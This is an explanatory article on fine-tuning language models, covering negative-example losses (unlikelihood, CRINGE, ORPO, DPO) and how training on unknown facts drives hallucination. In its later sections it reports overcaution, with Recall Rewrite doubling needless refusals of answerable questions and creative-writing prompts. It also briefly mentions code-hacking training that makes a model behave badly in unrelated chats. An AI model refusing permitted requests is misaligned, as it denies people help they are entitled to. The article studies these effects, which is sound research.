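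Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, began with a small test of how SFT affects the probability of bad replies. They fine-tuned the base model OPT-350M on only the chosen replies in HH-RLHF, a set of preference pairs from Anthropic, and tracked the probability of both the chosen and rejected replies. Both kinds became more likely, and some rejected replies ended up more likely than the chosen ones.

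Some of this is expected, because a base model has to learn to write chat replies, and learning this makes most chat replies more likely, good or bad. But a developer also wants the model to prefer the good ones.

Hong and colleagues argue that SFT doesn't push down the probability of rejected replies because of an "absence of penalty" in its loss. The loss includes the log probability of the correct token and multiplies every other token's by zero.

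This describes the formula correctly, but it's incomplete as an explanation. A model gives each possible token a score called a *logit*, $z_i$, and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Raising one probability therefore has to lower others. The gradient, which tells the training software how to change each logit, is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient. For a wrong token the gradient is $p_i$, which is positive, so a training step lowers its logit, and it lowers the most likely wrong tokens the most. The loss does penalize alternatives, so something else must have raised the rejected replies.

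### How a good reply pulls up a similar bad one

Suppose a user complains about a neighbor's noisy dog, and the model can give only three replies. The good one politely suggests talking to the neighbor and has probability 0.2. The bad one suggests sedating the dog, just as politely, and has probability 0.3. The third is an unrelated piece of web text and has probability 0.5.

Training on the good reply gives gradients of −0.8, 0.3 and 0.5. If each reply had its own independent logit, a step of size one would change the logits by +0.8, −0.3 and −0.5, and the bad reply would become less likely.

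A real model computes all its logits from the same parameters, so changing one reply's logit also changes those of similar replies. Suppose the good and bad replies' logits each also move by 80% of any direct change to the other. The good reply's logit then rises by 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.56, and the bad reply's logit rises by −0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.34.

| | Good | Similar but bad | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
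| Before training | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| After one step, independent logits | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| After one step, with spillover | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

With spillover, the bad reply becomes more likely and remains more likely than the good one, much as in the OPT-350M test. The training still helps a little, since the bad reply goes from 1.5 times as likely as the good one to 1.2 times as likely.

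*Discern Truth from Falsehood* gives a general formula for this, based on earlier work by Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. After a small training step on prompt $x$ with reply $y$, the log probabilities for another prompt $x'$ change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \, A(x') \, K(x', x) \, G(x, y).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $G$ is the gradient on the logits. $K$ measures how much changing the logits for $x$ changes those for $x'$, and $A$ converts the result into log probabilities. Hong and colleagues' explanation is about $G$, while the spillover in the example corresponds to $K$. The formula directly covers the prediction of only one token, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies it to the first token of a reply.

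The 80% figure is invented, and Hong and colleagues didn't measure the spillover in their model. But Ren and Sutherland also found that SFT on chosen replies raises the probability the model assigns to rejected ones, and they attribute this to the similarity between the two.

### Unlikelihood training

The most direct remedy is to add a penalty for the bad reply. In unlikelihood training, the loss on a bad reply with tokens $y^-_1, \dots, y^-_T$ is

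$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\left(1 - p_\theta(y^-_t \mid \text{all preceding text})\right).$$

A bad token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30 to this loss, one with 0.3 adds 0.36, and one with 0.01 adds 0.01, so the penalty is close to zero once the token is unlikely. Developers multiply this loss by a weight, $\alpha$, and add it to the ordinary SFT loss on good replies.

In the dog example with spillover, adding the penalty with a weight of 1 leaves the bad reply with a probability of 0.33 instead of 0.39. With a weight of 3, the bad reply falls to 0.21. But the penalty also lowers the probability of the good reply, because the two replies are similar, so the good reply reaches only 0.22 and the unrelated text rises to 0.57.

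Researchers first used unlikelihood training to stop models from repeating themselves. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, extended it to chatbots that contradict themselves. They used pairs of sentences that crowdworkers had labelled by whether the two contradict each other, one follows from the other, or neither. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability.

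A chatbot trained only on ordinary conversations assigned much higher probability to contradictions than to neutral sentences, with average perplexities of 12.5 and 36.7 respectively (lower means more likely). Li and colleagues suggest this is because a contradiction often repeats most of the words in the sentence it contradicts. After someone said they didn't like running, the model gave "I love running" a slightly higher probability than "I despise running".

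Unlikelihood training raised the perplexity of contradictions to 248.9 and that of neutral sentences only to 39.4. Given a neutral sentence and a contradiction, the model picked the neutral one 78% of the time, up from 18%. The effect was smaller with whole conversations as context, with the perplexity of contradictions rising from 35.9 to 63.5.

Unlike the original, the new model had also trained on the consistent sentences from this dataset, so not all of the improvement comes from the bad examples. But the consistent sentences alone are unlikely to have raised the perplexity of contradictions twentyfold.

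Some bad examples don't need human labels. For example, software can find repeated phrases in a model's own answers and penalize those tokens. On a set of long explanations, this cut the share of repeated phrases from 61.7% to 5.5%, and people preferred the new answers.

### CRINGE

Unlikelihood training lowers a bad token without indicating what should replace it. For *CRINGE*, Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, compare each bad token with one specific alternative. The software takes the model's most likely tokens at that point, leaves out the bad one, and draws an alternative from the rest, favoring the likelier ones. The loss for the bad token is

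$$L_{\text{CRINGE}} = \log\left(1 + e^{s^- - s^+}\right),$$

where $s^-$ is the bad token's logit and $s^+$ is the alternative's. If the bad token's logit is 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. If it is 2 points lower, the loss is 0.13. Training lowers the bad token and raises the alternative by the same amount, before any spillover. As with unlikelihood training, the software adds this loss, multiplied by a weight, to the SFT loss on good replies.

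CRINGE relies on the model's other likely outputs being reasonable. If the model's two most likely outputs are both insults, CRINGE may promote the second one. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a fairly good model and haven't fully tested how much its quality matters.

The trained model then writes new replies to the training prompts, a classifier labels them as good or bad, and the researchers train again with these replies added.

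The CRINGE paper tested the method on three tasks. In the safety task, a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot replied to toxic comments from Wikipedia. In the contradiction task, the same kind of model continued conversations in which it might contradict itself. The open-domain dialogue task used a larger model, BlenderBot 2, and about 22,000 conversations in which people had marked each of a chatbot's replies as good or bad. A classifier judged the first two tasks. The third was scored out of 100 by word overlap with replies written by people.

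| Method | Safe replies | Replies without contradictions | Open-domain dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.4% | 79.3% | 14.9 |
| Classifier chooses among drafts | 74.6% | 87.0% | 16.0 |
| Unlikelihood training | 86.7% | 92.3% | 17.5 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% | 17.8 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 96.5% | 17.8 |

The safer model didn't get worse at ordinary chat. Its word overlap with human replies rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.6. Training also worked better than using a classifier to choose among drafts, whereas a separate classifier had protected BlenderBot better than training did. BlenderBot could change the subject when its classifier flagged a draft, but the classifier here could only pick the best draft available.

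The 99.9% is less impressive than it looks, because the classifier that judged the final replies also labeled the model's replies during training. Adolphs and colleagues report that CRINGE also scored well on a separate tool, the Perspective API. On the open-domain task, repeating the process slightly lowered the score for topics that weren't in the training data, from 18.4 to 17.8, perhaps because of overfitting.

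A larger problem is that Adolphs and colleagues describe the starting model as the point from which the other methods begin, but don't report a version trained on the same good replies without the bad ones. The table therefore doesn't show how much the bad examples add, although it does show that CRINGE uses them better than unlikelihood training on most measures.

As with BlenderBot, some of the CRINGE model's safe replies just changed the subject. For example, its reply to an obscene remark was that it had a cat. When a user wished death on some people, the starting model's reply was that it wanted them to "go out with a bang", while the CRINGE model replied with sympathy and a question about hobbies.

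### A chatbot with a list of things not to say

Bae, Kwak and colleagues (2022), researchers at the South Korean company Naver, made the comparison missing from the CRINGE results. In *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models*, they trained a chatbot to phone elderly people who live alone. Its role ruled out many remarks that would be fine elsewhere. It wasn't allowed to invite someone for a walk, because it has no body, or to bring up the weather first, because it doesn't know what the weather is. It also wasn't allowed to offer to play a song.

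The researchers started with 250 dialogues written by people and had a large language model generate 25,000 more from them, writing both sides. Crowdworkers then marked the first line in each dialogue where the chatbot broke its role or stopped making sense. The researchers used the chatbot's lines before that point as positive examples and the marked line as a negative one. They discarded everything after it, since one bad line can spoil the rest of a conversation.

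Checking a dialogue took about 88 seconds, compared with nearly 20 minutes to write one. The checks produced 47,091 positive and 18,583 negative examples. The crowdworkers had to find the bad lines anyway to remove them, so the negative examples took almost no extra time to collect.

Bae and colleagues trained one model on the positive examples and another on both the positive and negative examples, using unlikelihood training for the negative ones. Crowdworkers then chatted with each model and flagged bad replies.

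| | Only prompted | Good replies only | Good and bad replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 35.83% | 4.72% | 3.82% |
| Reply doesn't make sense | 16.05% | 3.55% | 3.29% |
| Wrong persona | 6.24% | 0.76% | 0.23% |
| Breaks a rule about what it may offer or mention | 8.66% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| Perplexity of good replies | 2.65 | 2.07 | 2.48 |
| Perplexity of bad replies | 2.74 | 2.47 | 46.70 |

Most of the improvement came from the good replies. Adding bad ones lowered the error rate from about 4.7% (61 of 1,291 replies) to about 3.8% (57 of 1,497), a difference that chance could explain. The drop was clearer for persona and rule errors, which depend most on the chatbot's role. Together they fell from about 14 to about 5, although these numbers are small.

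The perplexities fit Hong and colleagues' finding. The model trained only on good replies assigned bad replies a higher probability than the prompted model did, though the two models may differ in other ways. Adding bad examples to the training made bad replies far less likely, but it also made good replies somewhat less likely.

Such a large change in perplexity had only a modest effect on conversations. One reason may be that most remaining errors were nonsensical replies, which are too varied for a list of examples to cover. The crowdworkers also chatted like ordinary users, so the test doesn't show how either model would respond to someone trying to provoke it.

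Bae and colleagues reduced errors to 2.56% by changing the system around the model. The system picked a reply from the approved lines when one fitted, and had the model write its own only when none did. Retraining with corrections from people's chats with the bot reduced errors further, to 2.00%.

### ORPO

ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimization, trains on preference pairs in the same step as SFT. It uses the odds of a reply,

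$$\text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1 - P(y)},$$

where $P(y)$ is the average probability per token (the geometric mean), so that a long reply doesn't score lower just for being long. The full loss is

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_{\text{chosen}})}{\text{odds}(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right).$$

The first part is the ordinary loss on the chosen reply. The second has the same form as InstructGPT's reward-model loss, with log odds in place of reward scores. If the chosen reply has an average token probability of 0.4 and the rejected one has 0.5, their odds are 0.67 and 1, and the second part is 0.92 before multiplying by $\lambda$. If the probabilities are swapped, it is 0.51.

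Hong and colleagues use a small weight, between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. They chose a ratio of odds because they found that a ratio of probabilities makes rejected replies too unlikely while the model is still learning the basic format.

The ORPO paper then repeated its first test using ORPO. The chosen replies became more likely by about as much as before, but the penalty now made the rejected ones less likely, as intended.

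On HH-RLHF, a reward model scored ORPO's replies above SFT's in 78% to 84% of comparisons, depending on model size. But the reward model was trained on the same preference dataset as ORPO, so its scores were likely to favor what ORPO had learned. In a more independent comparison judged by GPT-4, the answers of Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, beat those of OpenAI's DaVinci003 71.8% of the time after ORPO and 48.4% after SFT. When asked the same question several times, the ORPO version also gave more similar answers than a version trained with DPO, another preference method.

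### When pushing a reply down backfires

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) is a widely used way to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to changes.

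This loss depends only on how likely the chosen reply is relative to the rejected one, so it can improve even when the chosen reply becomes less likely. Suppose training lowers the chosen reply's probability from 0.4 to 0.3 and the rejected reply's from 0.1 to 0.01. The chosen reply goes from 4 times as likely as the rejected one to 30 times, so the loss improves. The combined probability of all other replies rises from 0.5 to 0.69. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that the loss can reach its minimum by driving the rejected reply's probability to zero, whatever happens to the chosen reply's probability.

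Training a model to prefer one response to another can shift probability to a harmful response. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models to say whether they agreed with a statement, using a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" became more likely.

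They attribute this to the vectors that models use to represent words. Training moves the model toward "No" and away from "Never", so what the two words share, including their negative meaning, partly cancels out. What remains can point toward "Yes". This is the spillover from the dog example in reverse, since making one reply less likely also makes similar ones less likely.

The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests by training it on pairs of its own replies. In over 70% of the pairs, both replies were already refusals, so the training made one refusal less likely in favor of another. The model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

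Razin and colleagues solved this by keeping only the 5% of pairs whose replies differed most in the model's internal representations. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen replies also prevented the drop, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. ORPO already includes an SFT loss, which might protect it, but Razin and colleagues didn't test ORPO.

A related problem arises when a rejected reply is already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* describes a "squeezing effect", in which lowering that reply's probability further concentrates probability on whatever output was already most likely. Running DPO for too long can therefore make even the desired replies less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the model's confidence in most replies fell much faster under DPO than under SFT at the same learning rate.

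*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), however, argues that many rejected replies remain useful, and that training should ease off lowering a reply's probability only once it is very unlikely. Unlikelihood training already does this to some extent, because its penalty shrinks as the reply becomes less likely. Cho and colleagues' version of DPO limits how much the model can reduce the loss by lowering the rejected reply's probability, so the model also has to raise the chosen reply's.

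### How much bad examples matter

Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, makes one of the stronger recent claims for negative examples. He fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model, on code hacking, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. During training, the model also reviewed its own replies for ethical problems and rewrote any that had them. Each original reply and its rewrite went into a DPO loss with a weight of 0.1. Another model gave this version an alignment score of 91, compared with 85 without any countermeasure. Kolář writes that attempts to steer the model with SFT alone, without negative examples, "were not successful".

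He gives no figures for those attempts, so readers can't tell how badly they failed. The good replies also had to counteract training that was making the model worse at the same time, which is unusual. The judge sometimes gave scores of 85 or 90 to harmless replies it merely disagreed with, so a gap of six points is hard to interpret.

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that no set of examples can fully specify what makes a reply good, because that depends on who is asking and why. Errors such as a false statement or a leaked address are easier to identify and list, so Cheng reasons that if training rules out enough of them, the remaining replies should be acceptable. Cheng cites research in which penalizing wrong math answers, without rewarding right ones, worked about as well as standard reinforcement learning.

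Cheng's argument works best when the model already has a good answer available, as it often does in math. Razin and colleagues show that training a model against one reply can make a worse one more likely. Safety rules are also less clear-cut than Cheng suggests, since models sometimes refuse harmless requests. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may still need positive examples.

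In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on the other side. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model already trained with SFT and used a reward model to sort replies to each prompt by quality. They then varied the chosen and rejected replies separately and measured the results on AlpacaEval 2, the chat test used for Tülu 3.

Improving the chosen replies raised the score by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the quality gap between chosen and rejected replies stayed about the same. Varying only the rejected replies changed the score by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

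Pan and colleagues also compared SFT on the best replies with a form of DPO that used the same replies as the chosen examples and the model's current output as the rejected ones. On one dataset, SFT scored 35.8 and DPO 37.6. On the other, they scored 18.7 and 19.0. The model had started at 12.7, so SFT on the good replies alone produced nearly all of the improvement.

But some of their results favor training with bad examples. On TruthfulQA, the test of common myths, SFT on the best replies from the first dataset scored 57.1. Ordinary DPO with the same chosen replies scored between 58.6 and 62.2, depending on which rejected replies it used. An average chat-quality score can also miss the rare but serious mistakes that developers usually collect bad examples to prevent.

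Bae and colleagues found a similar division. Training on good replies removed most errors, and adding bad ones seemed to help mainly with a few specific things the chatbot wasn't supposed to say. A developer who wants better answers overall should probably improve the demonstrations first. Bad examples look most useful for particular mistakes that remain, provided each example differs clearly from the reply the model should give instead.

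## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Even a correct, well-written demonstration can teach a model to guess if the answer depends on a fact the model doesn't know. Suppose a crowdworker is asked for the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo and answers "Solo". If the base model learned about the film in pretraining, SFT trains it to state a fact it already knows. If it didn't, SFT still trains it to reply with a title, and it may learn to give a plausible title whether or not it knows the right one.

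John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, used this example in a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023. According to The Decoder, he argued that demonstrations should match the model's knowledge, but that the people who write them usually can't tell what the model knows. He expected the same problem when a small model trains on ChatGPT's answers, because ChatGPT knows more than the small model.

The mismatch can also go the other way, when a writer answers "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered. SFT then trains the model to withhold the answer. Nothing in the question shows that only the writer lacked the knowledge, so the model may learn to express doubt about other things it knows. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) had already described how a model becomes overconfident when it imitates someone better informed and underconfident when it imitates someone less informed.

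### Why imitation favors a guess

A made-up example shows how the SFT loss encourages guessing. A training set has ten questions about where obscure people were born, each with a different city as the answer. The model can narrow each answer down to those ten cities but can't tell which city goes with which person. If it gives each city a probability of 0.1, its average loss is −log 0.1 = 2.30. If it puts half its probability on "I don't know" and 0.05 on each city, the loss is 3.00. Training therefore pushes it to name a city, although the guess will be wrong nine times out of ten.

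Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that models do learn this kind of blind guess. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions and chose the data so that the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model came to an even split between B and C.

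They also trained three models on trivia questions. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it learned to do this for new unfamiliar questions too. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" replies, but they were assigned regardless of whether the questions were familiar. It learned how often to give that reply, but gave it about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

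In an older test, InstructGPT's demonstration-only version invented fewer facts than either GPT-3 or the RLHF version, which seems to contradict Schulman. Commenters raised this result in response to *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023), an essay that expands on the lecture. But the test used tasks like summarization, where a model needs little knowledge of its own, and Goldberg applies the argument only to questions that a model must answer from memory.

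### Sorting facts by what the model knew

Training on unknown facts might also damage the knowledge a model already has. To test this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first measured what PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. For each set, they recorded one answer generated by always choosing the most likely next token and 16 randomly sampled answers, or 170 answers per question in total.

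| Category | How the model answered | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The top answer was always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | The top answer was sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only random samples were ever right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
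| Unknown | No answer was right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes over the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, a model trained without the unknown facts had almost the same accuracy.

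After 50 passes, the model had learned every answer in the training set, and the unknown facts had become harmful. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a formula to the results,

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If half the set is unknown, the formula gives 40.6% for a model that has learned only the known half and 36.4% for one that has learned everything. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that weren't in the training set.

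Training on unknown facts alone did the most damage. The model's accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Training only on highly known facts gave an overall accuracy of 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for training on maybe-known facts, so removing every fact that isn't highly known may lower accuracy.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". In a set where half the questions were unknown, this raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8%, and the gain persisted through long training. However, the model answered only 58.7% of the questions. Across all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, and wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. This trade is worthwhile only when a wrong answer is worse than no answer, as with medical questions.

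### Whether the model learns to guess or forgets

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that their model had learned to answer without relying on what it knew, much as Schulman had argued. A later study by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, points to another cause. They reasoned that if models simply learn to answer regardless of their knowledge, the names in the new facts shouldn't matter much.

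How much a model forgot depended heavily on the names of the invented places. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, such as "Loc_fcfb42", the model forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes the related finding that newly learned answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

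Interference explains why a model fails questions it used to answer correctly. Schulman was mostly concerned with questions a model could never answer, and Kang's experiments are more direct evidence about those. Both problems can occur in the same training run.

If the damage comes from interference, developers may not have to remove the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of the model. Ordinary SFT lowered accuracy on previously known facts by about 15 percentage points from its peak. The penalty reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. On Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, the penalty cut the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7.

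### Fitting replies to the model's knowledge

The other approach is to change the demonstrations. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared four ways of doing this, using 3,468 opening exchanges from OpenAssistant:

- **FLAME** replaces the volunteer's reply with one from the base model when a prompt calls for factual knowledge.
- **UNITcut** deletes claims that the base model considers improbable.
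- **Evidence Rewrite** starts from the base model's reply, like FLAME, but keeps only claims that Wikipedia supports.
- **Recall Rewrite** starts from the volunteer's reply and deletes claims that the base model can't recall.

For Recall Rewrite, GPT-5-mini writes five questions about each factual claim in a volunteer's reply, such as that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, and the base model answers each question twice. A claim stays if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the reply without the claims that failed, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left. About 79% of the factual claims passed this test for Qwen 3 4B, a small base model from Alibaba.

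The researchers asked the trained models about 500 varied subjects from a test called WildHalu, and for biographies of 500 people. Software split the replies into separate claims and checked each against a source. These are the results for Qwen 3 4B:

| Training replies | WildHalu: claims supported | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: number of supported claims | Biographies: refusals |
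|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| UNITcut | 81.2% | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

FLAME probably failed because a base model's own replies contain mistakes, and SFT then trains the model to repeat them. Recall Rewrite produced the most accurate replies, but the model refused to write half of the biographies.

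With OLMo 3 7B, Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 77.9% to 82.7% on WildHalu and from 37.3% to 47.3% in biographies. Refusals to write a biography rose from 3 to 120.

Becker and colleagues ran a further experiment with Qwen to test whether unknown claims were the cause. They kept the prompts and the number of refusals in the training set the same, and varied which factual claims stayed in the other replies. When the model knew all of those claims, 51.8% of its claims in biographies were supported and it refused 214 times. When it knew half, 39.5% were supported and it refused 13 times, and when it knew none, 39.1% were supported and it refused 4 times.

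All three models had trained on 302 refusals, so the number of refusals can't explain the difference. Kang's results suggest it arose because a model can learn to refuse when it lacks knowledge only if the training replies don't also show it answering in that situation. Reducing the share of known claims from half to none made little further difference, so even a moderate share of unknown claims may be enough to disrupt this learning. The replies also differed in how many claims they contained, which might account for some of the effect.

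### The cost in lost answers

With Recall Rewrite, Qwen made about 2,500 fewer supported claims in the biographies. Judging from the published percentages, unsupported claims also fell, from about 9,000 to 2,000. The biographies it did write averaged about ten supported claims each, the same as after ordinary SFT, while unsupported claims fell from about 18 to 8 per biography. Some of this improvement comes from skipping the obscure people, who are the hardest to write about.

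This is a large improvement for someone who wants a reliable biography. Becker and colleagues found that nearly all the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary model had made things up. On WildHalu, though, the model also refused to discuss some well-known subjects.

A test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions shows more clearly that Recall Rewrite causes over-refusal, this time on grounds of uncertainty rather than safety. In one part, the unanswerable questions contained made-up concepts in place of real nouns. Recall Rewrite raised refusals of these from 50.7% to 79.1%, but its published precision implies that refusals of answerable questions also rose, from about 24% to 47%. Needless refusals roughly doubled in the other two parts as well. In an instruction-following test, the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing that required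 few facts.

UNITcut looks like a better choice for a developer who wants to keep answers informative. It preserved nearly all the supported claims in biographies and made replies more accurate, though less so than Recall Rewrite.

Matching replies to what a model knows also makes human demonstrations harder to reuse. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote one set of replies that anyone could use, but Recall Rewrite needs a different version for each base model. Questioning the model repeatedly also takes a lot of compute, and Becker and colleagues say that large training sets will need a more efficient method.

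### Lookups and rewards for honest doubt

Lookup tools avoid much of the problem by adding the missing fact to the model's input. If a search result gives the film's title, the model can learn to copy it from the text rather than make it up. LaMDA's lookup training worked this way, and Schulman also recommended having models retrieve and cite sources.

The model still has to decide when to look something up. Gao gives the example of a person and a model that can both use a calculator, with a small penalty for using it. If the model is worse at mental arithmetic but imitates how often the person uses the calculator, it will use it too rarely. Demonstrations of lookups can likewise teach a model to search too rarely if people search only when they themselves are unsure.

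Rewards can address this more directly, because they depend on whether the model's own answer was right. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". If its chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3,$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than 0.6. With these rewards, the model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions. When "I don't know" also cost 3 points, it learned to guess. *TruthRL*, a 2026 paper, uses a similar approach and reports fewer wrong answers on several question-answering tests.

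It's harder to set such rewards for long replies, which often mix true and false claims. Schulman noted that ordinary RLHF rankings show which answer is better but not by how much, and that the people ranking the answers may lack the information to check a claim. A reward model can also give high scores to false claims about subjects it doesn't know. Kang and colleagues reduced this problem by training the reward model on fact-checked replies from its own base model, so that it learned to give low scores to unfamiliar claims. In biographies, 64% of claims were then true, compared with 53% using an ordinary reward model and 47% after SFT. Unlike Recall Rewrite, this method didn't reduce the number of true claims.

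In OLMo 3's official versions, preference training and reinforcement learning after SFT also raised the share of supported claims in biographies, from 30.7% to 51.8%. The number of supported claims rose slightly, from 4,638 to 4,860. Both final figures are higher than those for OLMo with Recall Rewrite, although Recall Rewrite was more accurate on WildHalu. The official versions used different training data, so these results don't isolate the effect of the methods. Becker and colleagues didn't test whether combining the methods would work better.

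Rewards seem better than demonstrations for teaching a model when to admit ignorance, but they can reinforce only replies that the model produces. Goldberg points out that a model may never say "I don't know" unless some demonstrations first teach it to.

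## Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on replies it wrote itself, including bad ones. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on conversations that people wrote to go well, so the data may contain no examples of what should happen after an assistant makes a mistake.

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of moles, meaning the animals in their lawn, and the chatbot gives advice about skin. The user replies that they have already tried traps. People writing demonstrations would rarely make this mistake, so the training set has few examples of an assistant noticing such a misunderstanding and correcting it. The chatbot might well continue to treat the question as one about skin.

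### How errors accumulate

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analyzed this problem for programs that imitate an expert, such as one that learns to drive in a racing game by copying a person. They found that the cost of errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the bound as

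$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the learner's expected total cost over $T$ steps, $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's, and each step costs at most 1. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the learner's average chance per step of acting differently from the expert in situations the expert reached.

If a chatbot has a 1% chance of error on each of its 20 turns in a conversation, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If the person it imitates makes no errors, the bound on the expected number of bad turns is 20² × 0.01 = 4. With 40 turns, the bound would be 16, because a longer conversation has more chances for an error and more turns that each error can affect.

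The expected number of bad turns is at most four, which happens if the model can only err on the first turn, with a 20% chance (still an average of 1% per turn), and never recovers. If errors are equally likely on every turn and last until the end, the expected number is about two.

If the model recovers at once, each error affects only one turn, and the expected total is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. Ross and colleagues give a general version of this result, in which the learner's expected total exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong step can add to the total if the expert takes over right afterwards. But $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in situations the learner itself got into, and a chatbot that makes errors on 1% of turns in people's conversations may have a much higher error rate in its own conversations.

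To train for those situations, Ross and colleagues propose a method called DAgger:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the training set, train again, and repeat.

In the paper that introduced it, DAgger did better than earlier methods at a racing game and at Super Mario Bros. A chatbot version would have people read the model's own conversations and write what it should say next, much as crowdworkers did when they corrected LaMDA's drafts.

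### When longer conversations are no harder

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the cost of errors doesn't have to grow with length. Their bound is for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expert's expected reward exceeds the learner's by no more than

$$8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

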